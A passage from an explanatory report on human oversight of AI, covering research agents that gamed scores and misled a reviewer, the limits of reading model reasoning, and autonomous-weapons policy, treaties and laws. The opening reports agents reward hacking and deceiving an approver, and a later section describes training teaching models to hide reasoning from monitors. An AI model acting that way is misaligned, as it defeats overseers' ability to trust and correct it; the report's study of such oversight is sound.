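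Some of the agents cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. In others, it had copied the format of a test or tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. The researchers reported none of the flagged methods as successes. But the monitor used the same Opus 4.8 model as the agents, and it may have missed some cheating.

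The larger doubt is whether automated research can be trusted on problems that have no reliable score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that, even if no AI system tried to sabotage the work, automated research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers might then release a dangerous system, believing the research had made it safe. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing failures that existing tests can measure. No test yet exists for whether a superhuman system will stay honest once its developers can no longer check it, and that is the question people would most like help with.

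### Looking inside a model and reading its reasoning

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Researchers look for patterns in its internal activity that go with particular topics, intentions or mistakes. One of Anthropic's classifiers already works this way. This approach is useful for oversight because it doesn't rely on the model's own account of itself. It still has large limits, though. A pattern that detects familiar lies may miss a new kind, and Thornley gives people's inability to check what agents have really learned as one reason for wanting another line of defence.

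Reading a model's written reasoning is easier, because many models write out their steps in ordinary language before they answer. Chen and colleagues' monitor read this text to look for cheating, and found one agent describing its repeated submissions as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". OpenAI's agents had also discussed the Hugging Face attack openly. But written reasoning can leave out how a model reached its answer, and training that punishes suspicious reasoning may teach the model to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour. OpenAI reports that this kind of monitoring became less reliable in its newest model. Because any of these checks can fail, some researchers assume that a system may be untrustworthy and test whether outside monitoring can still keep it from doing serious harm.

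## Laws, treaties and voluntary agreements on human control

Armies and companies that know how to supervise an AI system properly may still choose not to, because supervision takes time and money. Rules can take away that choice if someone enforces them. As of early December 2026, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and the American military mostly checks its own compliance with its policy on them. The main agreements between AI companies and the US government are voluntary. Civilian laws have more force because authorities can fine companies that break them, but the European Union's AI law exempts military systems.

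### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgment in advance, when deciding where, when and against what to release the weapon, so a person doesn't have to approve each attack.

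The directive sorts weapons mainly by who picks the target.

| Kind of weapon | Who picks the target | Special approval by senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Not required |
| Operator-supervised, defending bases, ships or vehicles against equipment such as missiles | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | Not required |
| Most other autonomous weapons | The weapon | Required before development and again before use in the field |

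Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says the first two kinds roughly match a human in the loop and a human on the loop. The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is quite precise. An operator who sends a missile against one particular formation of tanks has picked the target, whereas a missile that may attack any tank of a certain model picks the target itself.

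When special approval is required, three senior officials must agree at each stage. They check, for example, that the weapon will stop an attack or consult an operator if it can't finish within the intended time and area. They also check that it is protected against tampering and hacking. This is one of the few rules on military AI that directly address theft. The deputy defence secretary can waive the whole review if there is an urgent military need.

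The word "appropriate" gives the military useful flexibility, since an attack on a house requires deliberation that there is no time for when a gun must shoot down incoming missiles. But the word also makes a violation hard to prove. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the latest revision kept this ambiguous wording from the 2012 version.

The directive doesn't cover autonomous cyber weapons, so the military AI agent that Dubber and Lazar fear would not need approval under it, though other rules might apply.

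Outsiders can't easily tell how well the reviews work. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies them or to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A legislative text collected by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the defence secretary to notify Congress of every waiver within 30 days. The directive is internal policy, so the department can discipline staff who ignore it but can also rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

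### New orders and the record of compliance

In April 2026 the military revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes the unpublished text. According to the text, the military expects to move from systems in which a person starts each action to ones in which AI starts it while a person monitors. The text adds that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress may require fully autonomous systems, but warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, so the reply does not contradict what the text says about the future.

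In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to revise Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. A supervisor who only watches could satisfy that definition. Commanders remain accountable for protecting civil liberties, but the memorandum gives nobody a right to sue if they fail. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC dismissed the memorandum's assurances about constitutional rights as lip service.

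The best outside evidence on compliance comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. It examined a related set of rules, six principles for "responsible AI" that the Pentagon issued in 2021. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials working on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, but four said their project's requirements did not match them, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use.

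Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. The evidence is clearer about the office that promotes the principles, which had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Two months later, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO*. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The GAO can inspect the Pentagon's work and make recommendations, but it can't force the Pentagon to follow them. The Pentagon agreed to address the staff shortage, although its officials had said they were unlikely to fill the posts.

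The department wants to field autonomous weapons faster. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered preparations for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The president can create the command, but he must notify Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm its commander. On 2 December Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo had since set near-term deadlines for the work.

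### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

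Members agreed instead that a group of experts will spend two years drafting an "instrument", a deliberately vague word for a set of rules. The group will also recommend whether the rules should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). This is some progress, because earlier talks produced only possible elements of such a text. But the UN secretary-general had wanted governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

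About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had formally proposed treaty negotiations but couldn't get consensus. The Greek news site InfoCom reports that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure. Disputes over procedure also kept the conference from reviewing how well members follow the existing convention.

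Support is wider in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in the Assembly's disarmament committee. These resolutions don't bind anyone and governments risk little by voting for them, which may be why more states support them than pressed for binding rules in Geneva.

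### For and against a treaty

The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The case for a treaty is that these duties require judgments about a particular attack, but the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. This makes it hard for that person to judge the harm beforehand and for a court to decide afterwards who is responsible. The International Committee of the Red Cross therefore wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with limits on the rest.

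The United States and Russia have argued that existing law is sufficient. American officials also say that AI can spare civilians by making attacks more precise, and the June memorandum repeats this argument. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that some military leaders say the United States may have to build such weapons if its competitors do.

The argument about precision works against a ban on every autonomous weapon, but less well against a ban on unpredictable ones, which would still allow weapons that hit what their commanders intended. Competition is a harder problem because a treaty would be difficult to verify. A software update can remove a drone's need to wait for approval, and an inspector looking at the drone would see no change. A government that expects its rivals to cheat has a reason to stay out of the treaty, or to join and cheat too.

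Some observers and former military officials want governments to consider negotiating outside the convention. The treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster bombs were negotiated that way after talks requiring consensus stalled. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter than one that needs Russia's agreement, but it would mainly bind countries that already wanted the rules.

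### How a treaty could reach criminals

The UN human rights office warned before the conference that autonomous weapons aimed at people could become increasingly available to armed groups and criminal organisations unless governments prohibit them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). But a drug cartel can't join a treaty, so a treaty affects it only through what governments do at home.

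Export controls can help keep autonomous weapons from criminals by letting a government refuse sales to buyers who are likely to lose the weapons or pass them on. Human Rights Watch points out that the United States loses exclusive control of an autonomous weapon once the weapon leaves the country. Its safety then depends largely on the buyer's guards and on any protection against tampering. Governments can also limit and guard stockpiles so that criminals can steal fewer weapons.

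The third way is policing. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member country to make the acts it bans crimes for people in that country's territory. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. The resolution doesn't cover a drone that carries an ordinary explosive. A treaty on autonomous weapons could fill that gap by requiring similar laws.

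Laws, treaties and voluntary agreements all work better on factory-made weapons than on software that someone can send over the internet. A treaty would have affected the Russian freelancers' drone swarm only if Russia had joined it and Russian police had enforced it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

An AI supplier can set stricter limits on a military customer than the law does. When Anthropic tried this, the Pentagon declared the company a security risk.

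Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, as Arms Control Today reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic wouldn't give up its restrictions against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

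Anthropic argued that today's most capable models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatens privacy. The Pentagon argued that a commander must know whether software will do a lawful job when needed. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article, reports that, according to the court record, Claude refused some government requests about threat assessments and intercepted messages.

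American law does not ban fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 allows them after review. "Any lawful use" would therefore have left the decision to the Pentagon. The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a government but not the head of a software company. Anthropic's position has some force because voters can't judge weapons reviews they never see, and because the government can rewrite the directive. But Anthropic would presumably struggle to check whether the Pentagon was keeping to the contract's limits if Claude ran on a classified network.

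In February, after talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation goes further than ending a contract, because it also bars other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

The law 10 U.S.C. 3252 is mainly about adversaries who might sabotage a system. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that designating Anthropic under this law was unlawful. She found that the government wanted to make an example of the company for criticising it, and had no good basis for thinking Anthropic would sabotage its model.

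The other law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate a technology. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. The majority held that Anthropic's motives didn't matter, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would change Claude to block work the department considered authorised and necessary. It also rejected the claim that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" isn't the kind of risk the law describes, as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports.

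The rulings apply different laws, so they don't contradict each other. The appeals court delayed the effect of its decision, and Anthropic said it was considering further review. No later ruling appears to have changed the legal position by early December. The designation doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the federal government, and neither court decided whether AI should control weapons.

The June memorandum extends the Pentagon's position to other suppliers. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

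The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on. This protects soldiers if a supplier changes its mind, but it also seems to rule out a remote lock controlled by the manufacturer. The government itself would then have to be able to disable a stolen system.

### Civilian laws

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal duty of human oversight for civilian AI. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose staff or help run essential services. The maker must design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, reject its output and stop it safely. For some systems that identify people from a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must also give the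 people who oversee it training and authority.

National authorities can demand documents, order a system off the market and impose fines. Fines for breaching the high-risk rules can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). There is no record of compliance with Article 14 yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. When the duties take effect, authorities will find it easier to check that a system has a stop button than that its supervisor is paying attention, although the experiments on supervisors suggest that attention is harder to ensure.

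The EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on use, so the same software can be exempt in an army's targeting office and covered in a hospital. If an army lends a system to the civilian police, the Act applies to that use.

Several US states have passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the definition of an incident is narrow. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone. If no one is hurt, a developer must generally report only a model that deceives the developer to get around controls in a way that makes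 a catastrophe materially more likely, so it is doubtful that the break-in at Hugging Face would have qualified.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Illinois SB 315 covers audits as well as incidents. An audit can find a weakness before it causes harm, whereas a duty to report incidents helps only after a company has noticed one. OpenAI took months to notice some incidents.

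These laws apply to developers, so they do little about a criminal who already has an open-weight model on his own computer. Ordinary criminal law covers what he does with the model, but the police can enforce it only if they find him.

### Voluntary promises by companies

The federal government has mostly asked companies to cooperate. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites them to submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk, but companies can legally decline.

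On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. Its main weakness is that each company can presumably choose and pay its own auditor, who then has a reason not to offend the company. Publishing the auditors' full findings would make it easier for outsiders to judge their work.

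In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace of development, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match that commitment.

An evaluator inside a company can see training and internal tests that an outside auditor might never hear about. Most of the 2026 incidents began during training or internal tests, before the models reached customers. But the company still controls access, as OpenAI does under its November agreement with METR, Apollo Research and others. If a company broke its promise of access, the evaluator could resign and publicly say why, provided its contract allowed that.

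Coordinating the pace of development is harder. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals, so each has a reason to wait for the others to slow down first. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. The pauses in 2026 followed particular incidents, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

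### The dialogue between the United States and China

After a meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the American government announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue. The American government calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The next exchange was due by November.

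The announcement included no penalties and no inspections, so neither country can check what the other is building. An incident channel could still be useful. If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship in the spring because of a chatbot's mistake, American officials would have needed a quick way to explain the error, and Chinese officials would have needed a reason to believe them.
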